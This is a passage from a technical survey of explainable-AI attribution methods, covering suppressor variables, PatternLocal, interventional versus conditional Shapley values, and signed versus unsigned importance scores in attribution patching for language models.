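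Blurred backgrounds lowered the quality of the explanations in most cases. With randomly moved figures on blurred backgrounds, an edge detector called the Laplace filter did better than nearly all explanation methods, even though the classifiers were right on at least 99.5% of the images. PatternNet and PatternAttribution led on the linear problems but lost that lead on most of the non-linear ones.

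The backgrounds differed in more than blur, because the researchers kept the tasks solvable by adjusting how strongly the figure stood out. For moved figures, the figure's share of the mixture was 0.575 with unblurred noise but only 0.375 with blurred noise, so some of the decline may come from the fainter figure. The benchmark also did not establish that the classifiers used the neighbouring pixels to remove noise.

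### Suppression or salience

A later experiment from the same group suggests that suppression may not be the main source of false positives in images. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. They prepared three versions of the data:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark indicated a dog.
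- In the balanced version, half of each class had the watermark. It indicated nothing, but a network could use the marked background to remove the watermark from the animal.
- In the third version, no image had a watermark.

They then applied five attribution methods, including LRP and integrated gradients, to test images with and without the watermark. In all three groups of networks, the methods gave the watermark's area about twice the average importance of the image when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. If attributions reflected what a network had learned, the area should have received much more importance in networks for which the watermark indicated a dog. In a comparison of the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the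 watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%.

The watermark received the most credit in networks that had never seen one in training and so could not have learned to use it as evidence or as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with bright pixels coded as low numbers instead of high ones. The pictures were the same and the networks classified them about as well, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it. The researchers conclude that these attributions mainly follow salience, meaning bright areas and sharp edges.

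The result supports the complaint that popular methods do not show which inputs are related to the outcome. It also weakens the group's earlier explanation for this failure, since salience could explain some of the errors that *XAI-TRIS* attributed to suppressors. Clark and colleagues tested one network architecture with each method's default settings, so other architectures or settings may give different results. They also used absolute values throughout, which may have hidden a difference between informative and uninformative watermarks. A watermark that indicates a dog should mostly raise the dog score, whereas the contributions of an uninformative one may largely cancel out.

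The experiment also gives a practical reason to separate the two uses of a watermark. For the confounded networks, AUROC (here the probability that a random dog image scores higher than a random cat image) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped indicating dogs. The balanced networks stayed at 0.89 whether or not the test images had watermarks. An auditor can't distinguish the two kinds of network by a high importance score for the watermark, since both have one. But the auditor should try to repair only the confounded networks, because correcting the balanced ones would be unnecessary and might make them worse.

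### PatternLocal

The covariance correction applies to linear models, where one set of weights holds for every input. Gjølbye and colleagues adapted it to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal, which explains one prediction at a time:

1. Describe the input by a manageable number of features, such as patches of an image.
2. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around this input. The weights of the linear model are a filter and may credit suppressors.
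3. Take real examples from the training data, count those close to the input more heavily, and compute the linear model's score ỹ for each.
4. For each feature xⱼ, compute aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where λ is a constant that keeps the result stable when there are few examples nearby.

The last step applies Haufe and colleagues' correction to a neighbourhood instead of the whole data set. It uses the score ỹ rather than the true outcome, because using the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model.

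Their example combines two signals, s₁ and s₂, with a disturbance *d*:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The outcome is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂, so x₃ is useful only for removing the disturbance. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the slopes of this product are 1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 1 for x₃. A method based on slopes would give the suppressor as much credit as x₁. The linear model's score, however, is

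ỹ = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂.

The disturbance has dropped out, so x₃ has no covariance with ỹ. PatternLocal gives the three inputs credit in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.

This zero depends on the covariances of the whole data set, which change in a narrow neighbourhood. Examples close to one point show little of the correlation that the correction needs. Suppose that s₁, s₂ and *d* all have a variance of 1, that λ is zero, and that the weight of an example falls off with distance along a normal curve. Then x₃ receives 29% as much credit as x₁ if the curve has a standard deviation of 1, and 54% if the standard deviation is 0.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach the proportions of the original slopes. A user of PatternLocal therefore has to choose between explaining the individual case and removing the suppressor.

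On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the figures moved or when the class depended on a combination of two figures, except when moved figures appeared on blurred backgrounds. There it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, its maps matched the lesions better than LIME's in the examples shown, and the edge detectors failed because the lesions had no clear edges. Gjølbye and colleagues also report physiologically plausible explanations for a model that identifies imagined movements from electrical brain activity, although the correct explanations for such data are unknown.

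In the benchmarks, each method's settings were tuned until its maps came as close as possible to the true ones on a separate set of images. This is fair to all the methods, but most real applications have no true maps to tune against. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each case and inputs that line up with one another. Medical scans taken from a standard angle line up, but ordinary photographs often do not.

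### Inputs that matter only together

The condition has trouble with outcomes that depend on a combination of inputs. The standard case is XOR ("exclusive or"), in which y is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, y is 1 in half the cases where x₁ is 0 and in half the cases where x₁ is 1. Knowing x₁ alone therefore doesn't help to predict y, and the same holds for x₂. Together the two inputs determine y, but under the condition neither is important, even in a model that always predicts y correctly.

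Wilming and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. They concede that one can construct cases where an input is structurally related to the outcome but the statistical association cancels out, but consider these "rather irrelevant in practice". They also acknowledge that in image recognition, where an object can appear anywhere, the information may lie entirely in the relations between pixels, and leave a definition for such cases to future work.

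Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, but approximate cancellation can occur in ordinary situations, such as when sicker patients receive higher doses of an effective drug. In a small sample, a weak correlation is hard to distinguish from none, so a researcher who required important variables to be related to the outcome might dismiss the dose as unimportant.

*XAI-TRIS* widened the condition to include inputs associated with the outcome "by construction", meaning through the way the researchers generated the data. In its XOR images, both figures are always present. In one class, both are brighter or both are darker than the background, and in the other, one is brighter and one is darker. *XAI-TRIS* counts the pixels of both figures as important and describes this as equivalent to the original definition. But each figure is bright in half the images of each class, so a single pixel has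 the same distribution in both classes and the original definition would exclude it.

PatternLocal separates the inputs in a similar way. In the example with two signals and a disturbance, none of the three inputs is related to the outcome on its own, so the original condition would treat credit to x₁ and x₂ as a false positive, just like credit to x₃. PatternLocal sensibly credits x₁ and x₂, but it uses a different criterion, which is whether an input varies with the linear model's score near the case under study.

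Defining importance by how the data arose loses one advantage of the original condition, which anyone could test on data. To see why, suppose that a sensor is meant to report an outcome y of 0 or 1, but a disturbance sometimes flips the reading. A second sensor records whether a flip occurred. If flips happen in 10% of cases, the first sensor is informative and the second is a classical suppressor. If they happen in half of cases, independently of y, the first sensor is also unrelated to the outcome, and the readings follow the XOR table above.

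The same table can therefore describe two different cases. In the XOR case, both inputs matter by construction, because they jointly determine the outcome. In the sensor case, the first input is a noisy report of the outcome, and the second only records the noise, which makes it possible to correct the first. No statistical test could tell the cases apart, because all the probabilities are the same. Clark and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their experiments: goals such as finding shortcuts require knowledge of the inputs' causal roles, which current attribution methods cannot supply.

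## The view that an explanation must show whatever the model uses

A model that computes x₁ − x₂ gives a different score when x₂ changes and x₁ stays the same. Many researchers consider this enough reason to credit x₂. In their view, an explanation describes the function the model computes, so it should include every input that can change the output, even one that has no relation to the outcome.

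Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defended this view in causal terms in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A disease may cause a high blood reading, but the number entered for that reading causes the computer's diagnosis. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the program. Explaining the output means finding out what happens when those numbers change, which requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

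Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, added a requirement called Dummy, under which an input that the model ignores must receive no credit. Otherwise, someone checking a model for fairness might conclude that it uses a protected attribute when it does not.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the two sides their usual names. An explanation that is true to the model describes how a particular model responds to its inputs. An explanation that is true to the data describes relations in the world, which many models might capture. Chen and colleagues think both are useful but prefer the first for most applications.

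### Shapley values

All three papers deal with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In machine learning, the participants are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the score for one case and the average score. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the inputs in some order.
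2. Reveal their values one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected score.
3. Do this for every possible order, and average the changes for each input.

The second step is incomplete, because a model needs a number for every input, including those not yet revealed. The interventional (or marginal) version fills the gaps with values from the whole dataset. The conditional (or observational) version fills them with values from cases that match the inputs already revealed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. A suppressor works because it varies with another input, so the choice of version matters when a model uses one.

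Take the sensor model again, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and let *s* and *d* be independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In one case, x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2, so the signal is 1 and the score is also 1. The expected scores are:

| Inputs revealed | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| x₂ = 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

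In the interventional column, the missing input takes its average value, 0. In the conditional column, x₁ = 3 on its own suggests that signal and disturbance contributed 1.5 each, while x₂ = 2 on its own reveals nothing about the signal. The changes from one step to the next give the Shapley values:

| Version and order | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, x₁ first | +3 | −2 |
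| Interventional, x₂ first | +3 | −2 |
| **Interventional Shapley value** | **+3** | **−2** |
| Conditional, x₁ first | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional, x₂ first | +1 | 0 |
| **Conditional Shapley value** | **+1.25** | **−0.25** |

Both pairs add up to the score of 1, and the suppressor's value is nonzero in both. For a linear model, the interventional value is the input's weight times the input's difference from its average.

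The conditional version credits x₂, although the M-plot, which also uses the correlations in the data, gave it no importance. The M-plot corresponds only to the order in which x₂ comes first. The conditional version also includes the order in which x₁ comes first, and x₂ then shows how much of x₁ was disturbance. Wilming and colleagues explain that a suppressor is independent of the outcome but becomes dependent on it given the other input. An explanation can therefore be "true to the data" in the sense of Chen and colleagues and still credit an input that is unrelated to the outcome.

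The conditional value of x₂ is also harder to interpret. In this example it equals (s − d)/4, so it depends on the signal as well as on x₂. If x₁ were 6 instead of 3 and x₂ were still 2, the conditional value would change from −0.25 to +0.5, although the model would still subtract 2 and the interventional value would remain −2. Wilming and colleagues found a similar dependence on x₁ in their more general model.

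### Arguments over the two versions

SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, began with a conditional definition. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, its developers approximated them with the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional version was in fact the right definition, and that it was a mistake to try to improve it by bringing it closer to the conditional one.

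Their main example has two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1, and a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The interventional version attributes all of this difference to x₁, while the conditional version attributes 0.25 to each input. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten inputs to predict how the disease would progress, but the conditional version also credited the other seven.

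Chen and colleagues see a possible advantage in this. Their model of five-year mortality did not use body mass index, but the conditional version still credited body mass index because it correlates with inputs that the model did use. The conditional version could similarly reveal that a model relies on substitutes for a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

They also compared the versions in two experiments. In the first, they predicted loan defaults and replaced each applicant's most important inputs with average values, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the inputs by their interventional values. This was almost inevitable, because in their model an input's interventional value is exactly the change produced by replacing that input with its average.

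The second experiment simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. With a regression that tends to pick one predictor from a group of correlated ones, the conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes. Interventional values did about as well with a regression that spreads its weights over correlated predictors, and took seconds rather than hours. However, the other 960 genes had no effect on the simulated response, so an ideal regression would give them zero weight and none of them could serve as a suppressor. The experiment therefore tested how the methods share credit among correlated genes, not how they treat suppressors.

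The main objection to the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on inputs that combine values from different cases, and *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that these combinations can be highly unrealistic. This is harmless in a linear model, whose weights are the same everywhere, but a non-linear model may behave very differently on such inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how someone could exploit this with a model that decides entirely by race on every realistic input, but behaves differently on unrealistic ones in a way that gives race no credit. The explanation would mislead readers about the model's actual decisions because it would accurately reflect behaviour in situations that never arise.

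Practice is still divided. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls the interventional version dominant. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

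### When a suppressor changes in use

A practical reason to report suppressors is that a model can fail because of them. Suppose that someone replaces the second sensor with one that is twice as sensitive, so x₂ becomes 2d. The score is then

(s + d) − 2d = s − d.

In the case above, where the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 2, the score falls from 1 to −1. Over all cases, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, and the score has the wrong sign in a quarter of them. A model that had never used the second sensor would have a mean squared error of only 0.5 with its best score, x₁/2.

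An explanation that credited only x₁ would give an engineer no reason to expect this. The first sensor still works normally, so checking it would not reveal the fault. But the interventional values of x₂ would spread over twice their former range. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses such changes in attributions to monitor models when the correct answers are unavailable. The engineer could also notice the change by watching x₂ directly, but would need to know that the model depends on x₂ to see why it matters.

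Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt this kind of argument in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (later retitled *Explainable AI needs formalization*). A real disturbance affects both inputs, so if the heartbeat becomes twice as strong, the score is (s + 2d) − 2d, which is still *s*. Changing x₂ alone produces data that the original process could not have generated, and Haufe and colleagues see little use in studying how a model responds to such data.

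Their argument holds as long as the process stays the same, but a new sensor changes it. A suppressor therefore makes a model fragile only if the relation between the suppressor and the other input can change. If the disturbance disappears from both sensors, the model still works perfectly, because there is nothing left to subtract. This may be why the networks that Clark and colleagues trained with uninformative watermarks did equally well on images without watermarks. They contrast suppression, which often helps a model, with unstable confounding, which can make it fail on new data, but suppression can also be unstable, as the example of the new sensor shows.

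### Where credit for a suppressor misleads

Haufe and colleagues list the main reasons people use explanations: to check a model or its training data, to make scientific discoveries, and to find out what to change to get a different result. They argue that giving credit to suppressors can mislead people in each case.

An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, makes this easier to see. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simulation, the glucose level is

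G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, C averages 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so C is a classical suppressor. If G is 135, the probability of diabetes is 66% when C is 60 but only 0.3% when C is 100, because a large breakfast accounts for the high reading. The Shapley values accordingly show large breakfasts as evidence against diabetes.

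A doctor checking the model knows that one breakfast cannot prevent diabetes, and might reject a correct model. The mistake could do more harm with a protected attribute that serves only to correct other inputs, because an auditor who had the attribute removed would create the dependence that the audit was meant to prevent. The same thing happens in the sensor model, where the score x₁ − x₂ is uncorrelated with x₂, but a score using x₁ alone has a correlation of 0.71 with x₂.

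A researcher looking for discoveries might wrongly conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Repeating the analysis might not correct the error, because a stable suppressor can receive credit every time. The problem also affects inputs that carry information. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, patients with a high body mass index were more likely to have diabetes, but the conditional Shapley values suggested the opposite. The model also used two blood measurements that depended on both body mass index and diabetes, so high readings were weaker evidence of diabetes in heavier patients.

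When choosing an intervention, it matters whether one changes the world or only the number entered into the model. If the patient with C = 60 and G = 135 had eaten 40 more, glucose would have risen to 151, but the disease would be unchanged and the predicted probability of diabetes would still be 66%. If the patient eats 60 but reports 100, the predicted probability drops to 0.3%. The credit for C is therefore misleading as health advice, but it correctly describes the effect of a false entry, which anyone checking whether people can manipulate the model needs to know.

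Martin and Haufe propose a causal version of Shapley values that gives C exactly zero. It sets the other inputs by intervention in a causal model of the data, instead of observing them. Setting a patient's glucose to 135 by hand would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so the size of the breakfast would no longer be informative about the disease. Information about breakfast still counts, but only towards the importance of glucose.

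In the sensor example, this method gives x₁ a value of 1.5 and x₂ a value of 0. The disturbance affects both sensors, but neither reading causes the other. Setting x₂ by hand therefore gives no information about the disturbance in x₁, and x₁ receives the 1.5 estimated from x₁ alone. The values no longer add up to the score of 1, so they do not divide it among the inputs. The method also requires a causal graph of the data, which is often unknown. It measures what information the inputs give about the outcome, so it would produce the same result for a model that ignored breakfast.

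### What remains of the dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is explicit. For the case with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, an explanation could answer any of these:

| Question about x₂ | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the score change if someone enters 2 instead of the average, 0, and leaves x₁ alone? | −2 |
| How much does learning x₂ change the expected score, averaged over both orders? | −0.25 |
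| How does the score change if the disturbance itself rises from 0 to 2? | 0 |
| How much does x₂ alone reveal about the outcome? | 0 |

These answers are compatible, and both sides accept that different purposes call for different explanations. Chen and colleagues say that the choice of explanation depends on the application. Haufe and colleagues say that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer, and they grant that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses.

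The answer also depends on the case chosen for comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with someone of the same age, so that the explanation credits only things the applicant can change. The sensor case could likewise be compared with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, where the disturbance is the same but there is no signal. The credit is then +1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. An explanation that is true to the model can therefore give a suppressor zero credit, if one knows which input to hold constant. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study report which comparison it used and how it defined the absence of an input.

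The two sides still disagree about what an importance score should mean when nobody has specified the question. Haufe and colleagues want the score not to mislead readers who assume that an important input is related to the outcome. Janzing and colleagues want it to describe the program. Examples such as the breakfast one show that readers could make serious mistakes, but not how often they do. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the practical effect of suppressors on explanations is hard to estimate.

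They also disagree about whether one can understand a model from its function alone. Haufe and colleagues argue that one cannot, because the same weights can serve different purposes in different data. Suppose a lender's model subtracts an applicant's debts from their savings, and the two are independent. Its weights are 1 and −1, as in the sensor model, and a debt 2 above average also receives an interventional Shapley value of −2. Here the −2 is evidence against the applicant, whereas in the sensor model it is a correction to the other input. The function and the Shapley values are the same in both cases, so one can tell them apart only by knowing about the data.

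## The view that magnitude is the right measure of importance

Unlike a regression with ten inputs, a language model has too many internal parts to list in full, so researchers must first find the few worth studying. Most of their search methods rank the parts by the size of their effects and ignore the sign. The main argument for ignoring the sign is that positive and negative effects cancel when averaged over many prompts, so a signed average can miss a part that matters on every prompt.

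Suppose a model must choose between "he" and "she", and the readout is the logit of the right pronoun minus that of the wrong one. Head D always raises the logit of "he" by 2 relative to "she", and "he" is right on half of the prompts. Head E always raises the logit of the right pronoun by 0.5 relative to the wrong one.

| Head | Effect where "he" is right | Effect where "she" is right | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute values |
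|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| E | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing D would change the readout by 2 on every prompt, four times as much as removing E. The mean of the absolute values reflects this, while the absolute value of the mean makes D look as if it does nothing. The mean of the absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean, and the two are equal only when no effects have opposite signs.

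Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, a Google DeepMind paper on finding the important parts of large models, measure the gap between the two scores with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the absolute effects.

The ratio is 1 for D and 0 for E. They computed it for language models of several sizes on the task with two names, and report that cancellation between prompts is frequent.

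Size also depends less on convention than sign does. If a researcher subtracts the right answer's logit from the wrong answer's instead of the reverse, every effect changes sign but keeps its size.

Both averages understate a component that has a large effect on only a few prompts. A head that adds 3 on one prompt in six and nothing on the rest scores 0.5 on both, which is no higher than E's score. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components like this, which responded only to one particular name.

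### Images, tables and attention heads

Unsigned scores are older than research on the insides of language models. To show which pixels of a photograph influenced a classifier, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the class score for each pixel, which is how fast the score changes as the pixel's value rises. They then took the gradient's absolute value. For colour images, they used the largest absolute value across the colour channels.

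They gave two reasons for measuring importance by size. In a linear model, they thought it easy to see that the size of a weight defines a pixel's importance. In a deep network, a large gradient of either sign marks a pixel where a small change affects the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. Haufe and colleagues reject the first reason because the heartbeat sensor has as large a weight as the sensor that carries the signal. The second reason does not depend on the first, because it concerns only how the model responds.

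The sign of a pixel's gradient can also be meaningless to a reader. Brightening a white cup on a dark table increases its contrast and may raise the score for "cup", while brightening a black cup on a white table reduces its contrast and may lower the score, even though the pixels are evidence for a cup in both pictures. Reversing the brightness scale and adjusting the network to match would also flip every gradient, just as scoring Horst's verbal test by wrong answers instead of right ones would have flipped its weight.

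*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that discards negative values instead of taking their absolute values. It works on activation maps, which are coarse grids showing where in the image a network detected some pattern. The method weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets every negative value in the sum to zero. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) repeats the original reason for this last step, that only features with a positive influence on the class are of interest.

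The Grad-CAM paper interprets negative values as confusion between classes in the same image. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog may count against "cat", and clipping negative values to zero removes it from the map for "cat". Without clipping, the error in locating objects rose by 15.3%. Taking absolute values of the gradients lowered the error by 1.5%, but the maps looked slightly worse, and most of the test images contained only one class. These results support clipping as a way to locate objects, but they don't show whether someone who wants to know why the "cat" score was low should see the dog.

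*Grad-CAM++* (2017) moved the clipping to an earlier step, setting negative gradients to zero before combining the gradients into a weight. If a feature map has gradients of +3.0 and −2.8 at two points, their average is 0.1, but setting the negative one to zero raises it to 1.5. In a test on 2,510 images, a version of Grad-CAM++ that kept the negative gradients did worse than the original Grad-CAM. Some programs' versions of Grad-CAM also drop negative gradients, so two heatmaps labelled Grad-CAM can come from different calculations.

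Ranking inputs by their average SHAP values over a dataset requires absolute values, because positive and negative values cancel. Each value measures how far an input moves one prediction away from the average, so in a linear model an input's interventional values average exactly zero over the dataset. In the sensor model, where the values are x₁ and −x₂, both signed averages are 0. If the signal and the disturbance each have a variance of 1, the averages of the absolute values are 1.13 and 0.80. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) extended SHAP from single predictions to whole datasets with summary plots, and analysts now commonly rank inputs by their average absolute SHAP value.

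Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same idea to attention heads. They wanted to know how many heads a model could lose, so they multiplied the output of each head *h* by a number ξ_h, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is missing. Their importance score is

I_h = average of |∂L/∂ξ_h|,

where *L* is the model's loss, a measure of its error on one example. They found the absolute value "crucial", because strongly positive and strongly negative examples would otherwise cancel.

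"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reports an experiment that removed the 96 encoder heads of a translation model one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount. Four made the translations worse and four made them better. The paper's importance score ignores sign, so ranking heads by it does not separate the two groups.

Even so, by removing the lowest-scoring heads first, Michel and colleagues could remove 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those of the language model BERT, without noticeable harm. This order also worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each head. That is evidence for the unsigned score, but sign is not the only difference between the two orders, because the unsigned score uses gradients on individual examples while the measured effect is the change in performance on a whole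 test set.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect exactly, but it needs a separate run of the model for every component. If one counts each neuron at each position of a prompt as a component, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion of them in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record each component's activation, *a*.
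2. Run it on a second prompt, for example one with a different name, and record the activation there, a′.
3. Run a backward pass on the original prompt to obtain the gradient *g* of the readout with respect to every activation.
4. Multiply the change in activation by the gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g.

If the second prompt lowers an activation from 5 to 2, and the readout rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. The component supported the answer, because replacing its activation lowers the readout. The estimate assumes that the readout changes linearly with the activation, which is often untrue for large changes. Michel and colleagues' score is the absolute value of this estimate with a′ set to zero.

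Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average exact effect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the sign may be of interest, but use magnitude "as a measure of causal importance". In the estimate, however, they move the absolute value inside the average:

definition: |average of the exact effects|

estimate: average of |estimated effects|.

The change protects against errors in the estimates. Suppose that a component's exact effects on two prompts are +2 and −1, so its average effect is +0.5. If the estimates are +1.5 and −1.4, their average is only 0.05, and a search based on that number would probably miss the component. The average of their absolute values is 1.45, which overstates the contribution but keeps the component in view. (A further correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects on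 a single prompt.)

Overstating a component's importance is acceptable here because the ranking is only a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues take the components in order of their unsigned estimates and measure each one exactly by activation patching. A component that does not belong on the list adds one unnecessary test, but finding one that is missing could require testing everything else.

The exact test then follows the definition, taking the absolute value after averaging. Head D would therefore make the shortlist with a score of 2 but receive a contribution of 0 in the exact test. Finding heads like D would require keeping each head's exact effects on individual prompts, or at least the average of their absolute values.

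### Connections and positions

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same estimate to find whole circuits. They scored the connections, or edges, between components. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, they multiplied the change in *u*'s output by the gradient of the readout with respect to *v*'s input. They took the absolute value, averaged it over pairs of prompts, and kept the *k* edges with the highest scores. As with ACDC, which patches edges one by one, strong opposing edges stay in the circuit without being marked as opposing.

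The estimates can be rough. On a task where a small model completes a Python function's documentation, attribution scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in activation patching scores. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest using their method first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges. Like Kramár and colleagues, they treat the unsigned ranking as a first filter.

Scores can also cancel within a single prompt, because an edge exists at every token position. If an edge scores +5 at one position and −4 at another, its sum is 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores +0.5 at each of six positions, whose sum is 3. Summing absolute values gives 9 and 3 instead, which reverses the ranking.

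Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this matters for GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They ranked the edges twice, once by adding absolute scores over all positions and prompts, and once by adding signed scores over the positions of each prompt before taking the absolute value. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. When they applied one method to different parts of the data, the difference was only 3.9%, so chance variation in the prompts does not explain the 17.1% difference.

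Summing absolute values over positions causes a different problem. An edge that scores 8 at a single position ranks below one that scores 0.5 at each of 20 positions, although the first may do something specific and the second may do very little anywhere. Ranking edges by their largest absolute score instead of the sum changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

Haklay and colleagues address both problems by scoring each position separately. For prompts of different lengths, they group tokens into spans with a common role, such as the subject of the sentence. They then add the signed scores within each span and average over prompts, so opposite effects can still cancel in both steps.

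### Scores that cannot be negative

Some methods never produce a sign that one could keep. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a prediction backwards through the model and keep only the important connections. At each step, several vectors z₁, z₂, … add up to a vector *y*, and the importance of each depends on how close it is to the sum:

proximity of zⱼ = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0).

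Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the sum of all the proximities gives importance scores that add up to 1. The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt, and Ferrando and Voita report that it is about 100 times faster than searching by patching.

For the three heads that contribute +3.0, −2.8 and +0.2, treated as vectors with a single entry, the sum is 0.4:

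| Head | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (+3.0) | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B (−2.8) | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C (+0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Both large heads get a score of zero, and the smallest gets all the credit. Real outputs have hundreds of entries and rarely cancel so completely. But a vector that points exactly opposite to the sum always gets zero, however long it is, so the method can miss a component that removes information from the residual stream. The method is therefore closer to the clipping in Grad-CAM than to an absolute value.

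Researchers continue to develop unsigned methods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank attention heads and feed-forward weights without a second prompt that has a different answer. They collect gradients for 100 examples of a task, each in five wordings, and average over the wordings with the signs intact, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel. They then extract the main directions that each layer's gradients share. A part's score is how consistently its layer's gradients point the same way, multiplied by the share of the main directions that falls on that part. The first factor is the length of a vector and the second is based on squares, so the score is never negative. Zhang and colleagues describe gradient-based importance as "sign-agnostic".

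Kullback–Leibler divergence, when used as the readout, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. It is zero or positive whichever way they move. It works for tasks with no single right answer, but it does not distinguish a shift toward the right answer from a shift away from it. Zhang and colleagues note that searches with this readout can omit components that make important negative contributions.

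### Searching and reporting

The case for magnitude is strong when the aim is to avoid missing something. It is much weaker as a reason to give readers a score without a sign. All four heads below have a mean absolute effect of 2:

| Head | Effect on first half of prompts | Effect on second half | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| G | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| D | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| H | +4 | 0 | +2 |

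If nothing else in the model reacts, removing F lowers the readout and removing G raises it. Removing D helps on half of the prompts and harms on the other half. A reader who has only the score of 2 cannot predict any of this. Reporting the signed mean as well distinguishes F, G and D from one another, but distinguishing F from H requires the effects on individual prompts.

Taking absolute values can also make random errors look like importance. If a head has no effect but its estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average of their absolute values is about 0.8, higher than the 0.5 of the dependable head E. Using more prompts does not reduce this average, but it does shrink the signed average, to around 0.1 with 100 independent estimates. A high unsigned score with a signed average near zero may therefore come from a head like D or from noise, and measuring the effect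 exactly on individual prompts can show which.

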